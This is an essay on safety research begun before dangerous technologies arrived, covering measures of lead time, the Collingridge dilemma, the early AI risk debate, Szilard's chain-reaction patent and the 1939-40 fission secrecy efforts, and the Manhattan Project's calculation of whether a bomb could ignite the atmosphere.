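# Safety research done before dangerous technologies arrived, and what it implies for AI

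## What it means to study a danger before the technology exists

Anticipatory safety research is work on a technology's dangers, or on defences against them, that begins before the technology works or is in wide use. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret before anyone had discovered fission. Cryptographers began designing codes to resist quantum computers when no quantum computer could break existing codes. The practical question is whether people can do anything useful now about a dangerous technology that looks decades away, and whether anyone has done so.

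AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the future of AI, looked for cases in which someone acted on a danger fifteen years or more ahead. *Examples of early action on risks* has four entries, all about nuclear weapons and three of them about Szilard. In a wider search for *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a researcher spent about half an hour on each of some twenty leads and found none that clearly matched Szilard for foresight, although six looked worth further study. The search was brief and its standard was demanding, since it favoured people who acted on a new kind of threat with little scientific backing and little sign of whether their efforts were working. The shortage of cases is a reason for pessimism about early work on AI if many people tried and failed, but it is much weaker evidence if hardly anyone tried.

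### Five measures of time

Arguments about early action go wrong because "early" is a loose word. Five measures make it more exact. *Arrival* is the date of the first working form of the technology. *Warning lead time* is the years from the first sound statement of the hazard to arrival. *Research lead time* is the years from the start of dedicated safety work to arrival. *Response time* is the time from the first sound statement of the hazard to the first binding measure against it. *Adoption time* is how long it takes to put a finished safety measure into general use.

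An invented case shows how they fit together. In 1980 an engineer publishes a correct argument that someone could build a pocket device that opens any electronic door lock. No such device exists yet. In 1988 a university laboratory starts work on a lock that would resist it, and finishes the design in 1996. The first working device appears in 2000. A 2004 law requires the new lock in public buildings, and by 2011 nearly every building has one.

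| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | – | First working device | 2000 |
| Warning lead time | Engineer's argument, 1980 | Arrival, 2000 | 20 years |
| Research lead time | Laboratory starts, 1988 | Arrival, 2000 | 12 years |
| Response time | Engineer's argument, 1980 | First law, 2004 | 24 years |
| Adoption time | Finished design, 1996 | General use, 2011 | 15 years |

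Twenty years' warning sounds generous, and the laboratory even finished its design four years before the device appeared. Most buildings still stood open to burglars for up to eleven years. The research took eight years and adoption took fifteen, which makes twenty-three, so the laboratory would have had to start in 1977, three years before anyone had noticed the hazard. Put generally, a defence is in general use on the day of arrival only if

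research lead time ≥ years the research takes + adoption time.

Here the left side is 12 and the right side 23. Knowing how far off a technology is therefore helps very little without an estimate of how long the defence will take. The comparison is more favourable when the danger comes from the new technology itself rather than from its use against old equipment. If the safety measure is ready and makers are willing, they can build it into the first unit they sell, and adoption may take almost no time.

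The definitions depend heavily on two words, "sound" and "binding". H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, in 1914, eighteen years before James Chadwick discovered the neutron. If the novel counts as the first sound statement of the hazard, the bomb's warning lead time was 31 years. If the first was Szilard's 1934 patent, which described a chain reaction and its potential for explosives, the lead time was about eleven years. AI Impacts notes that Wells's bombs were small and burned indefinitely, unlike the real ones. A guess with the wrong mechanism gave physicists nothing to check or build on, so the later date seems better. "Binding" covers laws, treaties and conditions attached to research money, but not promises to be careful.

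Arrival is harder to date once the cases go beyond weapons. The bomb has an obvious date, July 1945, when the first one exploded, but climate change does not. People had been burning coal in steam engines for more than a century before anyone calculated how the carbon dioxide would affect the temperature, so if arrival meant the first working engine, every climate scientist would have a negative lead time. For a technology already in use, arrival has to mean the date of the first detectable harm. Someone who warned about car exhaust in 1908 would have been too late by the bomb's standard, because cars were already on the road, but decades early by the standard of detectable harm.

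This second date is less precise than the first, because it depends on how good the instruments are and how much evidence people demand before they call a harm detected. It also makes warnings look earlier than they were, because harm starts before anyone can measure it. Unlike ten years' warning of a bomb, ten years' warning of a detectable change in the climate may include several years in which the damage is already under way. Neither date suits a hazard such as a severe solar storm, which could damage power grids in any year.

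### Four kinds of early work

People who take a distant danger seriously can warn others, do technical research, hold back, or make rules. Many do more than one.

Warning means telling others about the hazard and leaving the remedy largely to them. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who could buy penicillin freely might take too little of it and so breed resistant microbes. Giving a warning takes little effort. The person giving it only has to be right about how the harm would happen and find somebody who will listen, which is often the hard part. According to AI Impacts, most of Szilard's fellow scientists took little interest in the nuclear danger for at least five years, partly because the physics still looked speculative.

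Technical research either works out how bad the danger is or builds a defence against it. Doing either for a machine that nobody has made is close to impossible with the usual tools of engineering. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an extract from a 2014 paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard make this point about AI. They argue that engineers can apply testing and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified) only to particular systems that already exist. They proposed to add "exploratory engineering", in which researchers reason from established laws to what a future machine could and could not do. Alan Turing did something like this in the 1930s, when he described the powers and limits of mechanical computers several years before others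 built them. Since the 1980s, physicists and computer scientists have also written algorithms for quantum computers too large for anyone to build at the time. Physics supplies the laws this method needs for a bomb or a warming planet, but it is much less clear what would supply them for AI.

Restraint means that researchers postpone or give up work they could do, or withhold the results. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked other scientists to defer certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until a conference could meet to discuss the risks. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, stresses that nobody had yet been harmed and nobody had performed a potentially dangerous experiment. Unlike warnings and calculations, a pause that holds can delay the technology's arrival and give everyone else more time. Restraint presumably works best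 when few people could do the experiment and they know one another.

Rule-making sets the terms on which work may go ahead. The 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which Berg's group had called for, recommended stricter laboratory barriers for experiments with higher estimated risk, and those recommendations became the basis for much of the later regulation. The response time ends only with a binding rule, because norms rarely have a date. Sundaram would define rule-making more broadly to include scientific training, professional norms and whatever else steers a field from within, which is a fair description of how scientists come to behave responsibly.

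### The Collingridge dilemma

All of this early work runs into a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects: people must know that the technology does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). These conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

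Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design or its use without much difficulty, but they could not foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or the demand for oil. Their grandchildren could see all of these but could do little about them quickly. Collingridge called the position in 1908 the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later position the "control horn". Control gets harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasises a political reason as well, which is that people and firms acquire an interest in keeping a widely used technology as it is. Poor prediction shortens the warning lead time, while entrenchment lengthens both the response time and the adoption time.

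If the dilemma held without exception, anticipatory safety research would be pointless, because researchers would know least when their work could change most. Collingridge thought that reliable forecasts of a new technology's social effects were out of reach, so he advised making decisions "corrigible" by choosing options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, and by keeping several options open rather than depending on one. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. They also point out that the dilemma is less severe than it seems, because people may know something useful about a whole class of similar decisions even when they know little about the technology in front of them.

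Croy accepts that corrigibility is valuable but doubts that it can replace foresight. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. A car maker in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to choose the most corrigible design would not have helped. Some prediction is therefore necessary, and Croy argues that it is possible because foresight comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, yet anyone could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908. This objection seems right, and it leaves room for anticipatory research. The useful question about a given hazard is how much people can know about it in advance, and on what grounds.

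A new technology can carry a familiar hazard. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases whose effects chemists already understand. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts most of the big environmental successes since 1980 as cases of this kind. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse because serious accidents are rare and have tangled causes, but a limited number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. Risks from scientific research itself, as opposed to products already on sale, have also proved more manageable than most. The article finds risks much harder to manage when the causal mechanism is new, when the harm depends on how people react, or when the technology is a broad and ill-defined capability. Advanced AI looks a good deal closer to these harder cases than to technologies with familiar hazards.

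Learning from experience also depends on surviving the early mistakes. Regulators have usually acted late on pollution and then caught up; millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The same article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. Collingridge's remedy similarly requires mistakes to be small enough to survive and correct. Where the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, people have to rely on work done beforehand, however little they know.

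### How the question reached AI

In AI, the question became a dispute about when the technology would arrive. In February 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers met at Asilomar, partly to recall the biologists' 1975 meeting there. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that members were generally sceptical about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. They also remarked that AI, unlike biology, was moving at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled the mood as one of careful study without urgency, and said that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was among those who remained sceptical. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that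 AI capable of malevolence would most likely take centuries, and called worrying about it an immense waste of time. A few months later Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared such work to fighting overpopulation on Mars, as reported in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replied that a date 200 years away is no comfort if developing safe AI would take 250 years, and cited cryptography against quantum computers as a field where an early start had already been fruitful. The other favourite example was Szilard, who had supposedly foreseen a terrible weapon years ahead and acted in time to reduce the risk. This story supported the case for early work so conveniently that it needed checking, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study in which the researcher Katja Grace set out to establish whether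 it was true.

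## Foreseeing the hazard: Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1940

The story that Grace set out to check begins on 11 September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, gave a lecture to the British Association in Leicester reviewing 25 years of work on turning one element into another. According to *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people who hoped to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine".

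Rutherford based his judgment on the high-voltage machines that physicists used to change atoms by firing fast particles at them. A proton, the nucleus of a hydrogen atom, could release far more energy than it carried if it hit its target, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used more energy than it yielded. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) quotes the version in *The Times*, where Rutherford calls this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was right about the machines but wrong to extend that judgment to every way of transforming an atom.

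Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, was living in London that September. He later recalled that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street near the British Museum. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would keep reacting without a machine to drive it. Popular histories date the idea to 12 September, the day *The Times* reported Ernest Rutherford's lecture dismissing atomic power, though historians dispute the exact date. The AI researcher Stuart Russell later used Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea together as a warning against confident experts. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from the idea to the discovery of fission, nine to the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve to the bomb.

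### How a chain reaction grows

Fission means that a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and a few new neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the material, and others disappear into nuclei that do not split. What matters is how many remain, on average, to split another nucleus. Physicists call this number the multiplication factor, *k*:

*k* = neutrons released per fission × share of them that cause another fission

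After *n* generations, one neutron has turned into *k*ⁿ neutrons.

| *k* | Neutrons after 10 generations | Neutrons after 80 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 10²⁴ |

A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms. If *k* is 2, a single neutron could in principle lead to the splitting of all of them in about 80 generations. If *k* is 1.1, it would take nearly 600. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and a chain started by one neutron includes 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting the first. For a *k* of 0.9, that total is ten.

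Uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so *k* exceeds one if more than 40 per cent of them cause another fission. A larger lump raises *k* because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface. In 1933 nobody knew of fission, or of any material that released more than one neutron per reaction.

### The secret patent, 1934 to 1936

Szilard filed a first patent application in March 1934 and a separate one covering the chain reaction in June. He completed the June application in April 1935. The British Patent Office accepted it in March 1936 and, at his request, withheld it from publication. The office published the text in 1949.

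Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, goes through the patent on his blog, Restricted Data. Szilard began well, with a chain reaction carried by particles that have roughly the mass of a proton, or a multiple of it, and no positive charge. Most of the detail after that is wrong. His main example has two steps:

carbon-12 + n(2) → carbon-13 + n(1)

beryllium-9 + n(1) → beryllium-8 + n(2)

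Here n(1) is an ordinary neutron and n(2) is apparently two neutrons stuck together, a particle that nobody had observed and that is too unstable to rely on. The carbon absorbs a pair and gives out a single neutron, and the beryllium absorbs the single neutron and gives out a pair. Each round ends with what it started with, so *k* is at best one and the chain doesn't grow. Wellerstein estimates that it releases about a hundredth as much energy as fission. Szilard also suggested a version in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and gives out two, which could have grown exponentially if the reaction didn't use up energy. In the final specification he wrote that two different kinds of neutron were "essential" to a chain, which is also wrong. Wellerstein concludes that the patent does not describe a bomb and barely describes a reactor.

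Szilard had come closer in his patent application of March 1934. He described "pure neutron chains", which need only ordinary neutrons, and named uranium and thorium as examples of unstable elements that might sustain them. The granted patent omits this passage. He picked the two elements because they emit alpha particles (helium nuclei), but that does not show that a neutron can split them.

The same passage appears in an undated draft in his papers, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, along with a calculation of how thick a spherical layer of the material would have to be:

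D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · rs = 0, where D = aw/3 and A = w/(af)

In this equation *r* is the distance from the centre, *s* the density of neutrons, *a* the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* its speed, and *f* the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. The first term describes neutrons drifting outwards and the second new ones appearing. The two balance at a critical thickness proportional to √(D/A), which equals a√(f/3). If it takes four times as many collisions to produce a new neutron, the layer has to be twice as thick. Szilard expected a layer just short of the critical thickness to give out a thousand or more neutrons for each one fed in, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.999. He also saw that a jacket of water or lead would reduce the thickness needed by scattering neutrons back. Bomb and reactor designers still have to do a version of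 this calculation.

In a comment on Wellerstein's post, a reader called Gene, who had once tried to get the official patent file from the British government, objects that Szilard deserves much more credit. Rutherford had proposed paired neutrons in 1920. Gene adds that, by the atomic masses published at the time, the beryllium reaction should have released energy, so the mistake was made by the physicists who had measured the masses. Szilard's draft supports this, since it says that beryllium had to be unstable if the accepted value was correct. Gene also quotes Szilard as writing that he could produce an explosion if the thickness exceeded the critical value. The colleagues who dismissed Szilard had never read the applications and thought atomic energy was impossible.

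Wellerstein replied that Gene was using hindsight to pick Szilard's correct ideas out from many incorrect ones. He argued that Szilard had listed uranium for a bad reason and had no grounds for thinking the reaction would run fast enough to explode before the material blew itself apart. Wellerstein seems right about the mechanism. Still, Gene has a good case that the errors were reasonable in 1934, and the critical thickness is hard to attribute to luck.

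This affects the warning lead time, because most of Szilard's mechanism was wrong, as Wells's had been. But unlike Wells, Szilard made a conditional claim that was correct and gave physicists something to measure, the number of neutrons released for each one absorbed. For that reason, the warning can still be dated to 1934, which gives a lead time of eleven years. A stricter count would start from Szilard's warnings of early 1939, after the discovery of fission, and give about six and a half years.

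Szilard's reason for seeking the patent is still unclear. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard was probably trying to get British officials to look at the idea and pay for experiments, because a secret military patent had to pass through both security and technical staff. Grace concludes, in MIRI's summary of the 2015 report, that the patent may have been meant either to hide the technology or to alert the military, and that it did neither. Hiding the technology would have been difficult anyway. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1934 and mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped start the British bomb programme.

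The lack of funding may have been fortunate, because an experiment that proves a hazard of this kind is real also brings the technology closer. Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements. Gene believes that Szilard would have found the neutrons from fission if he had tried uranium himself. Wellerstein doubts it, since Szilard planned to begin with other elements and was a better theorist than experimenter. If Gene is right, physicists everywhere would have known about fission several years earlier, when Hitler was already in power. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that Szilard was later glad, for this reason, that the search had not got going in Britain.

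### Why secrecy failed in 1939

In 1935 Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought the reaction would not work, suspected that he wanted patents to make money, and disliked secrecy on principle.

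In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, had been testing elements one after another but had not yet reached uranium. When he heard the news in January 1939, he knew what to measure. But his five years of thinking gave him very little lead on the physics. Ord notes that Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, while Szilard was in bed with a cold. He was years ahead of them in thinking about what to do, because he already had a plan for secrecy.

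Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work quiet, he replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article that draws on the physicists' papers and on interviews. By one account, Fermi had already estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. But he thought it unlikely that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

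Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi both wanted to be "conservative" but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought a conservative scientist should play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought he should assume it would happen and take precautions. Fermi was being cautious about what to believe, whereas Szilard was being cautious about how to act, like an engineer who builds a bridge for a load that will probably never cross it. Better measurements could not settle this quickly, because they disagreed partly about how serious each mistake would be. Germany might build the bomb first if Fermi was wrong, while Szilard's mistake would only delay some papers, though Fermi considered that a serious harm because he regarded open publication as a basic duty of science.

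Szilard wrote Joliot-Curie a half-hearted letter on 2 February, explaining that he was writing only in case he had to send a cable later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Szilard recalled thinking that night that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. He still disagreed but gave way because he was outnumbered.

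Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan despite doubting that it would work. The French declined, and on 7 April they sent *Nature* a second paper, in which they estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons.

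Weart's account of their reasons is the most useful part of the story for anyone planning a voluntary pause. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, but he had a laboratory to pay for, and coming second might have cost him the money for work on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the scheme came from two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and he could hardly believe that every other laboratory would keep to it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. An American news agency had also reported in February that a Washington team had detected neutrons from uranium. These neutrons came out some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction, but the French took the report to mean that the secret was out. Finally, they thought a bomb was many years away, which was correct for a bomb of natural uranium, the only kind anyone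 had seriously considered.

The second French paper did the most damage. It reported about three and a half neutrons per fission, which was about 40 per cent too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. At that figure, fewer than 30 per cent of the neutrons need to split another nucleus to keep a chain going, whereas if fission releases only two, half of them must. Within weeks George Thomson had warned the British government, and three German physicists had written to their authorities in two letters. Weart says that Szilard's group nearly succeeded. That seems generous, because three other physicists had thought of the chain reaction in about a week. A French agreement would probably have delayed matters by months, perhaps a year, and the outbreak of war in September would have closed the European journals anyway.

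### The Einstein letter

With secrecy abandoned, the Columbia group went back to publishing. *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) presented their latest results in the *Physical Review* of 1 August. The letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard arranged for Albert Einstein to sign is dated 2 August. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain in the immediate future. He called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable—though much less certain", according to the Nuclear Museum's text of the letter.

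This letter prompted Roosevelt to set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but according to Grace the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Physics World repeats the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb. The spending figures support Grace. Szilard recalled in *Answers to Questions* (1963) that Columbia received a $40,000 contract in 1940, and that he went on the payroll that November at $4,000 a year. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

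The American work sped up because of Britain. In 1941 a British committee reported that the United States could probably build a bomb without great difficulty. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, then bypassed Briggs and went to people who could act. One of them was Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, who took over the work and had the army building factories by the end of 1942. Wellerstein told Grace that if Einstein had never signed the letter, some other part of the government would have set up a similar committee, and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time. Ord gives Szilard more credit, for playing the largest part in getting the American government involved. Both can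 be right, since that early involvement accounted for less than one per cent of the eventual cost.

### Why secrecy held in 1940

Once the war began, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists did not, and Briggs's committee left the decision to them. In February 1940 Szilard acted on his own and asked the *Physical Review* not to print a long paper he had written on how to build a reactor. That spring he also tried to have other people's results withheld.

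The first concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Graphite is cheap and plentiful, but it works as a moderator only if it absorbs hardly any neutrons. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the 1939 papers go to print, then asked Fermi to withhold the figure, and he did.

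The second result came from Louis Turner at Princeton, who sent Szilard a paper in May. Turner had worked out that the common form of uranium, bombarded with neutrons in a reactor, should turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard saw that chemists could separate this element from uranium, which would avoid the enormous expense of separating one form of uranium from another. He persuaded Turner to delay publication.

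| Result held back in 1940 | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A reactor is feasible (Szilard, February) | French, German and Soviet physicists reached the general idea independently |
| Graphite absorbs very few neutrons (Anderson and Fermi, spring) | German physicists measured it wrongly and gave graphite up; Soviet physicists measured it correctly and published |
| A reactor can make plutonium (Turner, May) | German physicists worked it out in July 1940 and British ones in early 1941; the Soviet Union learned it from spies in 1943 |

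Weart gives the most weight to the graphite result. The Germans wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. He thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in the *Physical Review* that same year and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Withholding the plutonium result delayed Germany even less, since physicists there had the idea two months after Turner. Szilard's own paper may have been the most useful one to keep secret. By July 1939 he had worked out that a reactor runs best with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator, and the German team did not try this arrangement until February 1945. A long paper on reactors would presumably have revealed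 it.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on the first step of Turner's process. Its authors had not noticed any connection with bombs, but physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already asking journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would circulate the sensitive papers privately and publish them after the war with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit had closed off American fission research from public view.

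Breit's plan was close to the one Weisskopf had cabled to Paris, but the request now came from a committee of the Academy. In 1939 it had come from a few worried friends. A handful of editors could enforce the plan because they handled nearly all important American physics papers. Breit also did not need foreign laboratories to agree. Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing because of the war, and although Soviet physicists had not, his plan covered only American research. Above all, France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

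Breit's scheme was voluntary, so it does not count as the end of the response time. Government secrecy gradually replaced it between 1940 and 1943, six to nine years after the patent. Wellerstein regards the secrecy campaign as Szilard's most important contribution, because it gave physicists their first working system for reviewing papers on security grounds, and the government later built on that system. The physicists had expected the secrecy to be temporary. It also led Soviet physicists to guess that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known names had disappeared from the journals.

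Grace judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things might have gone. They may not have actually made much difference, since the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems about right given the table above. According to MIRI's summary, the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal, but that is true only of the first attempt. The results from 1940 are better evidence that secrecy did some good.

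### A race that may not have existed

Some critics argue that Szilard and his colleagues did harm. The scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany was hardly trying. In 1942 its leaders decided against an all-out programme because a bomb would take three or four years and they needed the men and materials elsewhere. The United States pursued one anyway, and at the peak spent about 0.4 per cent of national income on it in a year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The critics say the scientists brought the bomb forward by several years, perhaps ten, and that a weapon that arrived after Stalin's death in 1953 might have been more likely to come under international control. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

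Szilard could not have known in 1939 that Germany would not build a bomb. Ord defends the decision to race on the evidence available at the time, and even to some extent with hindsight. Germany had official backing for nuclear work before the United States did, and it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. In April 1942 its physicists got more neutrons out of an experimental reactor than they put in, three months before the Americans did. But Germany lacked enough first-rate scientists, having driven many of them abroad. This is a good defence of starting the race but a weaker one of continuing without checking on Germany's progress, and Ord himself finds it surprising how little the Allies did to spy on the German programme. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left the Manhattan Project, but hardly anyone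 followed him.

The charge is also hard to reconcile with Grace's and Wellerstein's findings. If the Einstein letter did not cause the American acceleration, it cannot have started a needless race. The criticism applies better to the British programme, which grew out of a 1940 memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch arguing that the best answer to a German bomb was a similar bomb. Szilard's admirers and critics both overstate the letter's importance. He probably did more to hasten the bomb as a physicist. The first reactor, which ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, used his lattice. According to the Nuclear Museum, it also depended on his work with suppliers to deal with the traces of boron that spoiled ordinary graphite. By then, other physicists on the project had already calculated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

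## Calculating the danger before the first test: safety work inside the Manhattan Project

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb would behave. They were discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb could fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and set off a much larger explosion. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air react too, the fire might spread around the world. Teller raised this hazard about three years before the first test, compared with a warning lead time of eleven years for Szilard's chain reaction.

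Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the first calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe calls the idea "absolute nonsense" and says that he quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. By then Oppenheimer had taken a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's later account, in which Oppenheimer was worried about hydrogen in the oceans as well as nitrogen in the air. In a recording for Web of Stories, Teller dismissed the danger from the oceans because the heavy hydrogen nuclei in water are too sparse.

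Bethe and Compton also remembered the outcome differently. Bethe thought his calculation had more or less settled the matter. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that more experiments were needed.

### How the calculation works

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, code-named Trinity. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war and apparently wrote an earlier report on it with Teller in 1943.

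A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore worked out both rates over a range of temperatures and compared them:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second

If the factor is above one, the air cools and the reaction dies out. For the energy released, they used

energy per nucleus per second = ½ × *N* × *σ* × *v* × 17.7 MeV

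Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and *v* is the average speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, *σ*, is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. An MeV is a million electron volts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature. One MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. The 17.7 MeV is the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium, the most energetic of the likely outcomes.

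Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the report used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as if every pair that touched would fuse. At a temperature of 10 MeV, this gives about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. In a second, more realistic version, slow nuclei mostly bounce off each other because of their electric charge, and fuse only by quantum tunnelling through the barrier that charge creates.

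Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, used this heat loss to explain why the Sun burns and the air would not. Radiation takes so long to get out of the Sun that the centre stays hot, whereas a small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

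The safety margin shrinks as the air gets hotter. One wartime calculation found that energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. The 1946 report, quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, put the safety factor at "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". Bethe put the air around a bomb at roughly one million degrees, whereas 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, so 1.6 was not the margin at Trinity.

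The hot region also had to be large, because fusion products would otherwise fly out of it before giving up their energy. The report considered a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. About one kilogram underwent fission in the Trinity test. In a region that large, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy through the Compton effect.

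### What the calculation left open

The report ends surprisingly cautiously given these margins. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It could not quite rule out some less simple way for the air to burn. It also warns that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity.

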